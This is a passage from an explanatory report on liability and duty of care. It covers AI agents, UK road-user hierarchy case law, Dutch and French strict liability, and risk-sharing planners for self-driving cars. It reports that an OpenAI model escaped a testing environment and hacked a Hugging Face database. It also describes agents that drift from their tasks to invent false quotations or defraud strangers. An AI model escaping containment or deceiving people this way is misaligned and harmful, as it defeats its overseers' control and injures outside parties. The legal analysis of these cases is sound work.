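The second change is a "malfunction doctrine". A victim who showed that an agent had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The doctrine matters because a customer locked in a shop may be unable to find an independent expert. Many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that make them, and may still own shares in those companies.

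For obvious malfunctions, the result would be close to strict liability, and Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow strict rule for the worst of them. The difference is larger when an agent makes an understandable mistake. If a medical model suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, he would not make its developer pay without proof of carelessness, because doing so might discourage companies from offering a tool that helps many other patients. Tilley would probably first consider whether the model had advised a doctor or replaced one.

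### Tool use, joint planning and drift

A 2026 proposal would make liability depend on how the user and the agent interact, distinguishing tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. The purchasing agent could cause the same harm in any of these ways. If the retail chain tells it to send the potter a false quotation from a rival, the chain is using it as a tool. If the chain asks for ways to lower the price, the agent suggests a false quotation and a manager approves it, they have planned the deception together. If the chain asks only for 500 bowls at a good price and the agent invents the quotation itself, it has drifted from its instructions.

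The distinction is useful because one agent may behave in all three ways on the same day, whereas Interface's scale gives each agent a level of autonomy. The manager who approved the lie is an obvious person to blame. When the agent drifts, it may matter more how its developer trained it and whether the chain was monitoring it.

The usual rule about employers also works badly when an agent drifts from its task. An employer does not normally pay for wrongs that an employee commits for his own purposes, as with the private trip in the Florida car case. Ramakrishnan describes a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds an unconnected stranger on the way. If courts treated the agent like an employee, the user and the developer might both avoid liability because the agent had strayed so far from its task.

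Sorting cases by interaction may show who should be sued, but it does not settle whether negligence or strict liability should apply. It also makes the potter's claim depend on conversations between the chain and its agent that she never saw. She would need the records, and a company that kept none could pass off drift as bad luck.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and, acting on its own, hacked into an online database belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of a misbehaving model escaping from a leading AI company and causing trouble outside it.

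In a negligence case, a court would consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions against a foreseeable escape. Other rules fit the incident poorly. Some American courts have begun to treat software as a product, which can make its maker liable without proof of carelessness. But as Ramakrishnan points out, product liability covers things that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was using this model internally. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has no such limit, but the third Restatement confines it to physical harm.

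Hugging Face might have trouble winning damages even if it sued for negligence. Ramakrishnan discusses an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and security. Under American accident law, the company generally couldn't recover that money, so a court would have to base a new duty on the criminal law on hacking.

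The European Union has gone further in treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, a court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

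The Directive is less strict than Weil's proposal. It requires a defect, and an agent can injure somebody without being defective. Even when there is a defect, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers harm such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Neither Hugging Face's costs nor the potter's lost income would qualify.

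American law may become more uniform. In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project on principles of civil liability for AI. Such principles can describe the law and also recommend what it should be, but courts do not have to follow them.

### Does the victim's weakness matter?

None of these rules makes liability rise steadily with the victim's weakness. For Weil and Henson, whether a company is strictly liable depends on how dangerous the activity is. If an agent injures a frail pedestrian and a fit adult, its operator owes both compensation, and the pedestrian's frailty affects only the amount. Tilley's rule also protects everyone equally, though the loss of human attention will often matter more to the frail pedestrian, because a fit adult can watch out for a robot that fails to detect him.

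Product liability may even direct attention away from the weaker party. Some American courts judge whether a product is defective by what its buyers expected. After a criminal turned fertiliser into a bomb, a federal appeals court rejected a victim's claim against the manufacturer because she could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a court could judge a delivery robot by what the people who order meals expect, rather than what a child on the pavement would expect.

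Under the EU Directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the particular needs of the group of users the manufacturer intended it for. A reading tutor for children must therefore be safe for children. The child who meets a delivery robot is not one of its intended users, so her lawyer would have to rely on the general test of whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

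Ramakrishnan comes closest to making liability depend on the victim's weakness. He notes that courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss in relationships with "stark asymmetries of dependence and vulnerability", and he uses this as one reason for the new duty not to release agents that commit fraud. But the duty would help the potter only if the purchasing agent lied to her. She would have no claim under it if the agent correctly guessed that she needed cash and waited until she accepted a low price.

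## Do road rules that put most responsibility on the most dangerous vehicles work?

Road rules come closer than most law to stating the scaling claim outright. Since January 2022, *The Highway Code*, the official rulebook for roads in England, Scotland and Wales, has placed "the greatest responsibility to take care" on people in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm. The Netherlands and France instead make motorists pay for most injuries to people on foot or on bicycles. The British rule concerns how people drive, while the Dutch and French rules concern who pays for injuries. They need separate tests because a country could compensate injured people without preventing injuries.

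### The ranking and what it asks

The Highway Code ranks road users by how much danger they are in. Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022) gives the order, from most to least at risk, as pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists, cars and taxis, vans and minibuses, and lorries and large passenger vehicles. Children, older adults and disabled people are more at risk than others. Rule H1 assigns responsibility in roughly the opposite order. Lorry drivers have among the most responsibility and cyclists among the least, though cyclists must still reduce the danger they pose to pedestrians.

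The Code lists motorcyclists both among the people most likely to be injured and among the drivers with the greatest responsibility. This makes sense, because a lorry can crush a motorcyclist who could himself kill a child. The care a motorcyclist owes depends on whom he meets, as it must if duty of care scales with power over those nearby. But the Code doesn't specify how much more care each step in the ranking requires.

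Under Rule H2, drivers, motorcyclists, horse riders and cyclists turning into or out of a road at a junction should give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross that road. Cyclists should also give way to pedestrians on shared cycle tracks. Under Rule H3, drivers and motorcyclists should not turn across the path of a cyclist or horse rider going straight ahead.

Under H1, everyone, including pedestrians, remains responsible for their own safety and other people's. The rule also includes a reminder that other people on the road may have poor sight, hearing or mobility that isn't obvious, which is close to what the House of Lords held in *Haley*.

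The Code uses "must" where breaking a rule is a crime, as when a driver fails to stop for someone on a zebra crossing. Most of H1 to H3 uses "should" or states a principle. A driver who ignores these provisions commits no offence, but an injured person can use the breach as evidence in court. Guildhall Chambers' *Updates to the Highway Code* (2022) stresses that the changes did not create strict liability. A breach doesn't prove negligence, and a driver who followed every rule may still have been negligent.

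The ranking doesn't include delivery robots. Rule H2 reserves the pavement for pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs and on mobility scooters. But by Rule H1's reasoning, a robot that can break a child's ribs should owe the child more care than the child owes it.

### A car as a dangerous weapon

British judges were taking a car's destructive power into account decades before 2022, mainly when they divided the blame for an accident. If an injured person was partly at fault, the court reduces her damages by an amount it considers fair given her share of the responsibility. To judge that share, it looks at how much each side's conduct contributed to the injury and how blameworthy each side was.

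In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver hit a pedestrian who had failed to notice the car. The trial judge put 25% of the blame on the pedestrian. The Court of Appeal raised this to 50% because each had a clear view of the other for 200 yards. The House of Lords restored the 25% figure. Lord Reid pointed out that someone walking at three miles an hour is rarely a danger to anyone, while a driver's inattention can be disastrous.

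The pedestrian's conduct was much worse in *Eagle v Chambers* (2003). Karen Eagle, who was 17 and upset, was walking down the middle of a well-lit seafront road in Great Yarmouth late one evening in 1989. Passers-by urged her to get off the road, and she swore at one of them. At least two other cars avoided her. The driver who hit her had drunk enough to impair his driving, and he did not brake or swerve. The trial judge put 60% of the blame on her, but the Court of Appeal reduced it to 40%. Lady Justice Hale said a court could count the "destructive disparity" between a car and a person as part of the driver's blame. According to a summary of the case, she thought it very rare for a pedestrian to be more responsible than a driver, unless the pedestrian had suddenly moved into the car's path.

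That exception was at issue in *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015). On a January evening in 2004, a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit country road in Scotland and ran out from behind it. A driver who had seen the bus hit her at about 50 mph. The limit was 60, but the trial judge found that a careful driver who saw a bus there would have slowed to between 30 and 40. If the driver had done so, the girl would have got across. He told the court that if children ran out unexpectedly, it was not his fault.

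The trial judge nevertheless put 90% of the blame on the girl for "reckless folly". An appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%. Lord Reed, for the majority, reasoned that a 13-year-old may lack an adult's judgment, and that even an adult would find it hard to judge the speed of approaching headlights at dusk. He also reasoned that the danger of a car at that speed made the driver's carelessness more serious. Two of the five judges dissented because they thought the lower court had been entitled to choose 70%.

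Lord Reed admitted that nobody can show such a figure to be correct. The driver had failed in a duty to someone else, whereas the girl had failed to look after herself, which is a different kind of fault. Judges also risk counting the car's power twice. Worthington and Madan, in *Liability in road traffic accidents involving pedestrians*, cite a 2015 decision in which the court considered a car's destructive capacity under both causation and blame. Lord Reed answered that the heading a judge puts it under should make no difference to the total.

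The same reasoning applies to cyclists, who are more vulnerable than drivers but can do more harm than pedestrians. road.cc's *Cycling and the law* discusses a cyclist who collided with a pedestrian, Ms Brushett. The judge held them equally responsible, and the cyclist had to pay part of her damages.

A car's power affects the division of blame only after the pedestrian has proved that the driver was careless. Worthington and Madan compare two cases that show how much proving carelessness depends on what the driver could see. In one, a 17-year-old jogged out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, was visible for 0.6 seconds before a car hit him at about 25 mph, and recovered no damages. In the other, a driver saw an eight-year-old and other boys playing on the pavement but kept going at about 30 mph. The judge found that she should have slowed to 25 and moved toward the middle of the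 road, and the eight-year-old recovered 80% of his damages. Courts call the burden on someone driving past children at play "exacting" because children are vulnerable and unpredictable.

### In court since 2022

Lawyers disagreed about how much the new rules would change. Horwich Farrelly's *Changes to the Highway Code* (2022) suggested that judges might assign pedestrians even less of the blame in cases like *Eagle* and *Jackson*, but did not expect a major change, because courts had always considered the differences between road users. So far Rule H1 seems to have had little influence on reported judgments. Serious injury claims take years to reach trial, so many recent judgments concern crashes from before the rule existed.

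One such crash involved an eight-wheeled tipper lorry and a seven-year-old girl. She had been waiting with an adult at a junction near her school for several seconds, in plain view, but the driver did not see her. As he turned at just over 11 mph, she ran into the side of the lorry and it crushed her. Her lawyers relied on the new duty to give way to people waiting to cross, arguing that it reflected what careful drivers should already have been doing. The judge rejected her claim. According to Keoghs' *Context is everything* (2024), he said drivers need not stop every time someone on the pavement seems to want to cross. He also accepted that stopping a lorry among so many pedestrians could be dangerous, because the driver might not see them all when he set off again.

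Keoghs represented the defendants and welcomed the ruling. The judge's remarks about the new rule were not essential to his decision, so they don't bind other courts. Still, the case involved one of the most dangerous vehicles on the road and one of the most vulnerable people, and the judge decided it by asking what a reasonably careful lorry driver would have done. LexisNexis' *MW v Wilkinson* (2025) describes a similar result. The court found that a driver who hit a child near a school, 25 minutes after lessons ended, had not been careless, because 20 mph was slow enough. It rejected the argument that the driver should have slowed to between 10 and 15 mph.

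Clyde & Co's *King of the road (or path)* quotes a Scottish judge who went further, saying that pedestrians, cyclists and people pushing prams have no priority over each other on cycle paths. Two cyclists, both riding at about twice a safe speed, had collided where two paths met, and he held them equally to blame. His remark is hard to reconcile with the part of H2 that asks cyclists to give way to pedestrians on shared tracks. On his view, anyone running delivery robots on such a path would have only the general duty of reasonable care to guide them.

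### One collision in three countries

According to the road safety institute SWOV, Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act 1994 makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, whoever was at fault. The owner can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, roughly an event for which nobody could blame the driver. Courts never accept this defence when the victim is under 14, and the owner pays for all of the child's losses. Victims aged 14 or over receive at least half of their losses, and the rest depends on how far they were to blame.

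France's 1985 *loi Badinter* is stricter still. Cycle Law Scotland's *Report on Strict Liability* (2012) explains that a driver cannot plead force majeure. A pedestrian loses compensation only if her own "inexcusable" fault was the sole cause of the accident, and French judges interpret this very narrowly. Under Article 3, people who are under 16, over 70 or at least 80% disabled lose compensation for their injuries only if they deliberately sought the harm.

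Suppose that the girl in *Jackson* had injuries worth £1 million. The table shows roughly what she would receive in each country, and how the result would change if she were 30 or if the driver had been careful:

| Pedestrian | Driver | Britain | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 | Careless | £500,000 | £1 million | £1 million |
| Aged 13 | Careful | Nothing | £1 million | £1 million |
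| Aged 30 | Careless | Probably £500,000 or less | At least £500,000 | £1 million |
| Aged 30 | Careful | Nothing | At least £500,000, barring force majeure | £1 million, unless her inexcusable fault was the sole cause |

The countries differ most when the driver was careful. In that case, British law leaves the whole loss with the girl, while Dutch and French law shift it to the driver's side. The British result is also much less predictable. On these figures, she would have received £100,000 after the trial and £300,000 after the first appeal, and she waited eleven years for the Supreme Court's decision. Under Dutch law, her claim would have depended mainly on her age.

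One disadvantage of simple rules is that they can create abrupt cutoffs. When a Dutch child turns fourteen, the compensation she is guaranteed falls from all of her losses to half, though she is no better at judging traffic than she was the day before. British judges can adjust compensation more gradually. The cases that Worthington and Madan collected include reductions of 20% for an eight-year-old and a third for a ten-year-old.

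Neither law scales with power in any detail, since the driver of a small car owes as much as the driver of a lorry for the same injury. French law stops the driver's insurer from paying a child less because she was careless, but it doesn't give her more than a blameless adult would get for the same broken leg. According to SWOV, the reason for the Dutch version is that young children mostly don't realise that what they are doing is dangerous. Both laws therefore belong to the payment version of the scaling claim. They show that a country can apply it to ordinary driving, which American courts exempt from strict liability because it is so common.

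### When nobody can prove what happened

The Dutch and French rules also help people who cannot prove their case. *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In December 2021, a car turning into a slip road hit Maina Rai as she walked home with her sister. She suffered a brain injury and could not give evidence. It was dark, both women wore dark clothes, and part of the car's frame had blocked the driver's view. No tyre marks or cameras showed where the car had hit her.

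The High Court accepted that a turning driver has a heightened duty to watch for pedestrians. But it found that Rai had looked the wrong way, and it could not determine whether she was already well into the road when the car began to enter it. She had to prove negligence, so that uncertainty counted against her, and she received nothing. In the Netherlands, the car's owner would have had to prove force majeure, so she would probably have recovered at least half of her losses. In France, she would probably have recovered all of them.

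Cycling UK's *What's the best way to make sure injured cyclists are compensated fairly* points out that severe injuries often erase the victim's memory of the crash. A rule that requires victims to prove fault can therefore be hardest on those who were hurt the most. Cycling UK, a charity that campaigns for cyclists, wants Britain to presume that the driver is liable. It accepts that insurers would then sometimes pay people who had caused their own injuries, but considers this less unjust than leaving someone disabled for life without compensation because she could not remember what a careless driver did. This argument is persuasive where drivers must have insurance, because thousands of policyholders share the cost of a mistaken payment, while an uncompensated victim bears the full cost of her injuries.

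### Do drivers take more care?

It is much harder to show that any of these rules prevents injuries. Drivers can't follow a rule they have never heard of, and many in Britain had not heard of the hierarchy. When the rules took effect, a third of 13,700 drivers surveyed by the AA, a motoring organisation, did not know about the changes, according to Wards Solicitors' *How will the new Highway Code rules affect you* (2022). Auto Express' *Are cyclists safe on UK roads* describes later AA research in which 42% had not heard of the hierarchy and another 12% thought it wasn't true. Gardner (2025), writing for the law firm Hugh James, sees signs that awareness rose somewhat in just over a year, but not enough given that a mistake about these rules can be catastrophic. The two AA surveys asked about different things, so comparing them can't show whether awareness rose.

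Casualty figures don't show whether the hierarchy works either. In Great Britain, pedestrian deaths rose from 361 in 2021 to 405 in 2023, while cyclist deaths fell from 111 to 87, according to the Department for Transport. The hierarchy may not have caused either change. Pandemic restrictions kept many people at home in early 2021, and the amount of walking, cycling and driving changed afterwards. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to compare similar roads with and without them, but the rules took effect everywhere at once.

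The Dutch and French laws are older, but their effects are just as hard to measure. Cycling UK expects presumed liability to make drivers more cautious, but concedes in a footnote that nobody can prove this. Most countries with such laws adopted the principle in the 1920s, when there were few cars and nobody was collecting road statistics, so there is no useful baseline for comparison. The more recent laws mostly strengthened existing rules. Cycle Law Scotland reports, for example, that Dutch judges usually favoured cyclists even before the current law.

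Cycle Law Scotland, a legal practice for cyclists, warns against attributing the 66% fall in the death rate among French cyclists between 1990 and about 2012 to France's 1985 law. French roads were already becoming safer before the law, and deaths fell especially fast after 2002, when the government began a campaign against speeding and drunk driving. Even after that improvement, more cyclists died per kilometre in France than in Britain, which had no such law. The director of the Danish Bicycle Dealers Association told Cycle Law Scotland that drivers and cyclists in Denmark don't really take note of the country's similar liability rule, though he thought it might make drivers more cautious.

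Opponents sometimes argue that these laws make cyclists reckless, since somebody else will pay. SWOV says there is no evidence of this and thinks it unlikely, because a cyclist who rides into a car will be hurt whoever pays the hospital bill. Shavell made the same point about pedestrians. The reasoning is sound, but SWOV doesn't cite a study that tested for the effect and found none.

American states provide a better natural experiment because they changed their liability laws at different times, and some never did. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). Some states had adopted no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and give up part of their right to sue the driver who hit them. Cohen and Dehejia found that these laws led to more traffic deaths, and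 that deaths also rose when more drivers had insurance.

The first finding suggests that drivers take more care when they are liable, which would support the Dutch and French approach. But the evidence is indirect, because the American laws reduced liability between motorists in general, while the European ones increase it toward people outside the car. The second finding suggests why the benefit in Europe might be small. If a French driver injures a child and is liable for £1 million, his insurer pays it, and he may lose a discount on his premium. In 2011 Norman Baker, the British minister responsible for cycling, cited research that drivers respond more to the prospect of being hurt, going to prison or losing their licence than to anything involving insurance.

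A company with a thousand delivery robots has more reason than a human driver to respond to liability. Its premiums will probably reflect its own accident record, or it may pay for smaller injuries itself. It can also slow every robot near children with one software update. So liability could still change how companies program their machines, even though the evidence that it works on human drivers is weak.

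## How should a self-driving car share risk with people outside it?

When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, leaving her a wider gap makes her safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the risk to the car's passengers. Human drivers make this trade-off by instinct, but the designers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance how much each person's risk counts. They can therefore program the car to follow some version of the claim that a duty of care scales with power.

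### Scoring a path

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner meant to distribute risk fairly. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user nearby. It rules out paths above a risk limit if a safer one exists, follows the path with the best score on a measure that includes risk, delay and discomfort, and repeats the process a moment later. If every path exceeds the limit or leads to a collision, the planner considers only risk.

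Each person's risk is their expected harm, R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues measured harm as the probability of a serious injury, which they estimated from American crash records. It depends partly on how much a collision would change each party's speed, and the lighter party's speed always changes more. If a 1,500 kg car moving at 30 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. The model also treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles.

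The planner therefore accounts for much of the car's power over a cyclist, but it leaves out age and other personal characteristics on principle. It gives a child and an adult on foot nearly the same harm score, although the crash tests described earlier found that the same robot could injure a child much more seriously. The planner will tend to underestimate the car's power over children, which is what the precaution version of the scaling claim depends on.

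### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose the car has two ways to overtake. Path A passes close to the cyclist, while path B gives her more room and takes the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The figures are illustrative:

| | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| Path B | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0053 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 |

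A planner that minimised total risk would choose A. One that protected whoever was in most danger would choose B, because the cyclist faces the most risk on either path and B reduces that risk by 30%.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine five principles. The first, minimising the average risk, favours A. The second, equality, penalises differences between people's risks and favours B. If only these two applied, with equal weight, A would total 0.0025 + 0.0030 = 0.0055 and B would total 0.00265 + 0.0003 = 0.00295, so the planner would choose B, which has the lower total.

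The third principle, priority for the worst-off, works less well than its name suggests because it compares the worst injury possible on each path and ignores how likely that injury is. Suppose a collision would do the cyclist 0.8 units of harm on either path, with a probability of 0.5% on A and 0.35% on B. If nobody could suffer anything worse, the principle would treat the paths as equal, even though she is 30% less likely to be hit on B. It would protect her better if it compared risks instead.

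The fourth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. If the limit were 0.0030 for any one person, the planner would have to reject A. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit for society to decide, because setting it means deciding how much danger people will accept in exchange for mobility.

The fifth principle, responsibility, comes closest to the scaling claim. The planner gives less weight to risk to people who bring danger into traffic, including everyone in a motor vehicle, and the reduction depends on the vehicle's mass. In the example, reducing the weight of the passenger's risk by a fifth makes the two paths' totals equal at 0.0048, and any larger reduction favours B. But the planner also gives less weight to risk to people who break traffic rules. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light and the planner halved the weight of her risk, the totals would be 0.0030 for A and 0.0039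 for B, so the car would take A and pass close to her.

Weighting the cyclist's risk more than 1.25 times as heavily as the passenger's would also favour B. The double-counting objection applies here, because her figure of 0.0040 already reflects how badly a car would injure her. Anyone who prefers B needs another reason, such as equality or the fact that the car creates most of the danger.

### Results in simulation

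Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving equal weight to every principle they tested. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, while the car's own risk stayed at a similar level. Pedestrians and cyclists were still in more danger than the car's occupants.

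The crash results were less conclusive. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They also switched off the responsibility principle because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so the results don't test the part of the planner closest to the claim that duty of care scales with power. They had tested the software only in simulation when their university announced plans to try it on real streets (TUM, 2023).

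Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner by trial and error on 1,300 recorded American traffic scenes, then tested it on 75 new ones. The table gives the average risk scores under their strictest risk limit:

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner reduced the risk to others by three quarters, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting people. The ethical planner's further gain was small compared with the variation between scenes. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but under their loosest limit the car was at lower risk with the selfish planner.

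In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist along a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard planner tried to squeeze past her, while the ethical one stayed behind. Li and Okhrin gave cyclists no extra weight in the ethical part of the score, although the ordinary driving score penalised hitting a pedestrian or cyclist one and a half times as much as hitting a car. The training also made cyclists and pedestrians unrealistically easy to predict, because the software estimated risk from the paths they actually took, with random error added.

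People outside the car may also not know what it is about to do. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, give the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may look safe in the car's sensor data but dangerous to the surprised driver. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for ignoring differences in what each party knows and in how badly a crash would hurt them. The criticism is fair about knowledge but not about injury, because the planner calculates harm separately for each party.

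Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and highway driving. A selfish planner minimised the car's risk, an altruistic planner minimised everyone else's, and a collective planner minimised the average of the two. Compared with the selfish planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put the car in much more danger and often reduced other people's risk only slightly more than the collective planner did.

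This is good evidence against ignoring the passengers, but it doesn't show that equal weights are best for a cyclist, since nobody tested anything between equal weight and no weight. The other road users again followed fixed paths, and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain those road users were about the car.

### Who should bear more of the risk?

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission proposed using self-driving cars to correct existing inequalities on the road (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They recommended comparing each group's share of injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2% of the hours people spend on the road and 8% of the deaths, their share of deaths would be four times their share of exposure. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists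 or give them more space until that ratio fell.

Bonnefon and colleagues want to protect everyone equally, which takes more care around cyclists because they have no car body to protect them. They deny that this means valuing a cyclist's safety more than anyone else's. They would also let cars take more care around children, wheelchair users and people with poor sight, provided the car could detect them reliably. Unlike the priority version, their proposal would stop the extra care once the groups were equally safe.

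It also protects passengers, because making one group safer must not raise the harm to another above its current level. In the example, path B exposes the passenger to a risk of 0.0025. Choosing paths like B would be acceptable if overtaking in an ordinary car exposed passengers to a risk of 0.0030 and other manoeuvres were also riskier in an ordinary car. If the risk in an ordinary car were 0.0020, always choosing paths like B would make passengers worse off than they are now.

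In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey focuses mainly on roads that self-driving and ordinary cars share. He expects self-driving cars to belong mostly to richer people at first. If those cars always protected their occupants, they would shift danger onto people who couldn't afford one. In one of his cases, a bus swerves into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff with 31 people aboard. If it steers into the rock face, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A car that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane, causing about 28 expected deaths instead of 0.1.

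Berkey argues for spreading risk equally unless there is a strong moral reason not to. Reducing the total harm is one such reason, so between two cars he would normally choose the path with the lower total. But he thinks cyclists and pedestrians may be entitled to more protection than this gives them, because people who choose to travel by car create far more danger than people who walk or cycle. He would therefore probably choose path B. Fletcher made a similar argument about non-reciprocal risks, but he used it to decide who should pay after an accident rather than who should be in danger beforehand.

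Some of the people who build these cars agree. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had helped to develop self-driving vehicles. The interviewers described a car that must either hit a fallen boulder, killing its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Eight experts refused to sacrifice the pedestrian, even when the interviewers changed the number or ages of the victims, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Three insisted on saving the occupant. One expert applied the argument about accepting risk even to children in the car, since their parents had accepted the risk for them. The argument is weakest there, because those children have no more choice about the danger than a pedestrian does.

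Berkey's argument about wealth is also weaker for driverless taxis, whose passengers may be poorer than the cyclists they pass. He grants that cheap rides would reduce the inequality but doubts they would remove it quickly. Manufacturers might object that nobody will buy a car that doesn't put its occupants first, so everyone would lose the benefit of safer vehicles. Berkey accepts that a safer but unequal road would be better than no improvement, but he doubts that these would be the only options if buyers learned how much safer the cars are. He thinks every company has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that favours its occupants, but that once one company has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. That makes the duty fragile in a competitive market, which is a good reason to put it into law.

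*Various Vulnerabilities in Highway Hierarchies* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) explores whether the Highway Code's hierarchy of road users could guide a self-driving car when a crash is unavoidable. The hierarchy is attractive because it ranks people by how much protection they need, so a car could follow it without judging whose life is worth more. In the paper's interviews, however, five experts thought a victim's character or value to society should matter.

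The hierarchy would still be a poor rule for choosing whom to hit. If the car always protected the higher-ranked group, it would have to risk killing five people in a van to spare one pedestrian a bruise. Giving each rank a weight would avoid that result, but the Code doesn't include weights. The hierarchy also couldn't help a car choose between two adult pedestrians. It works better as a reason to slow down early, when the car can still avoid hitting anyone.

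### The law in the EU and Britain

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles prohibits the driving system from putting the safety of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. A planner that protected only its passengers would break the first rule. Neither rule settles the choice between paths A and B, since a planner could choose either without putting the passenger first.

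The second rule limits the priority version. A car whose brakes had failed could not give a child's life one and a half times the weight of an adult's. But the rule applies to unavoidable dangers to life, so it shouldn't stop a car from slowing down near a school because children run into the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes the roads safer overall. The Act does not specify how to divide the remaining risk between passengers and pedestrians. A vehicle could reduce total injuries and still be more dangerous to cyclists, like the robots in the earlier example, which were safer on average but worse for frail pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues would require that no new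 model or software update leave any group of road users at greater risk than under ordinary driving.

### Injuries on real streets

The most injury data comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

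The researchers calculated the human rates from police crash records and mileage figures. They adjusted these rates for unreported injuries and for where Waymo's cars drive most, and left out motorways. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with national averages, though a different estimate of unreported injuries would change the result. The researchers also worked for Waymo. Still, the differences are so large that such errors are unlikely to explain most of them.

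The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a new self-driving car may also have safety equipment unrelated to automation, such as better brakes, that older cars lack. The Waymo figures also combine many software versions and do not separate children from adults. They show that a driverless fleet can injure far fewer vulnerable people, but not that it does so by giving them extra weight, since constant attention and quick braking could produce the same result.

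A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows the difference between reacting well and taking care beforehand. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

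That comparison concerns how quickly the car reacted, and is little help in judging whether it should have been going more slowly. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so on Waymo's own figures, braking from 17 mph to 6 takes roughly as much distance as braking from 16 mph to a standstill (17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²). With the same braking, a car that approached a little over 1 mph more slowly might have stopped in time. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at that hour. A planner can slow down in advance if it accounts for the likely presence of hidden children instead of waiting until it detects one.

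### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

People may take advantage of a car that always gives way. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, made this argument in 2018 by treating a street crossing as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If they know a self-driving car will stop, they can walk out whenever they like.

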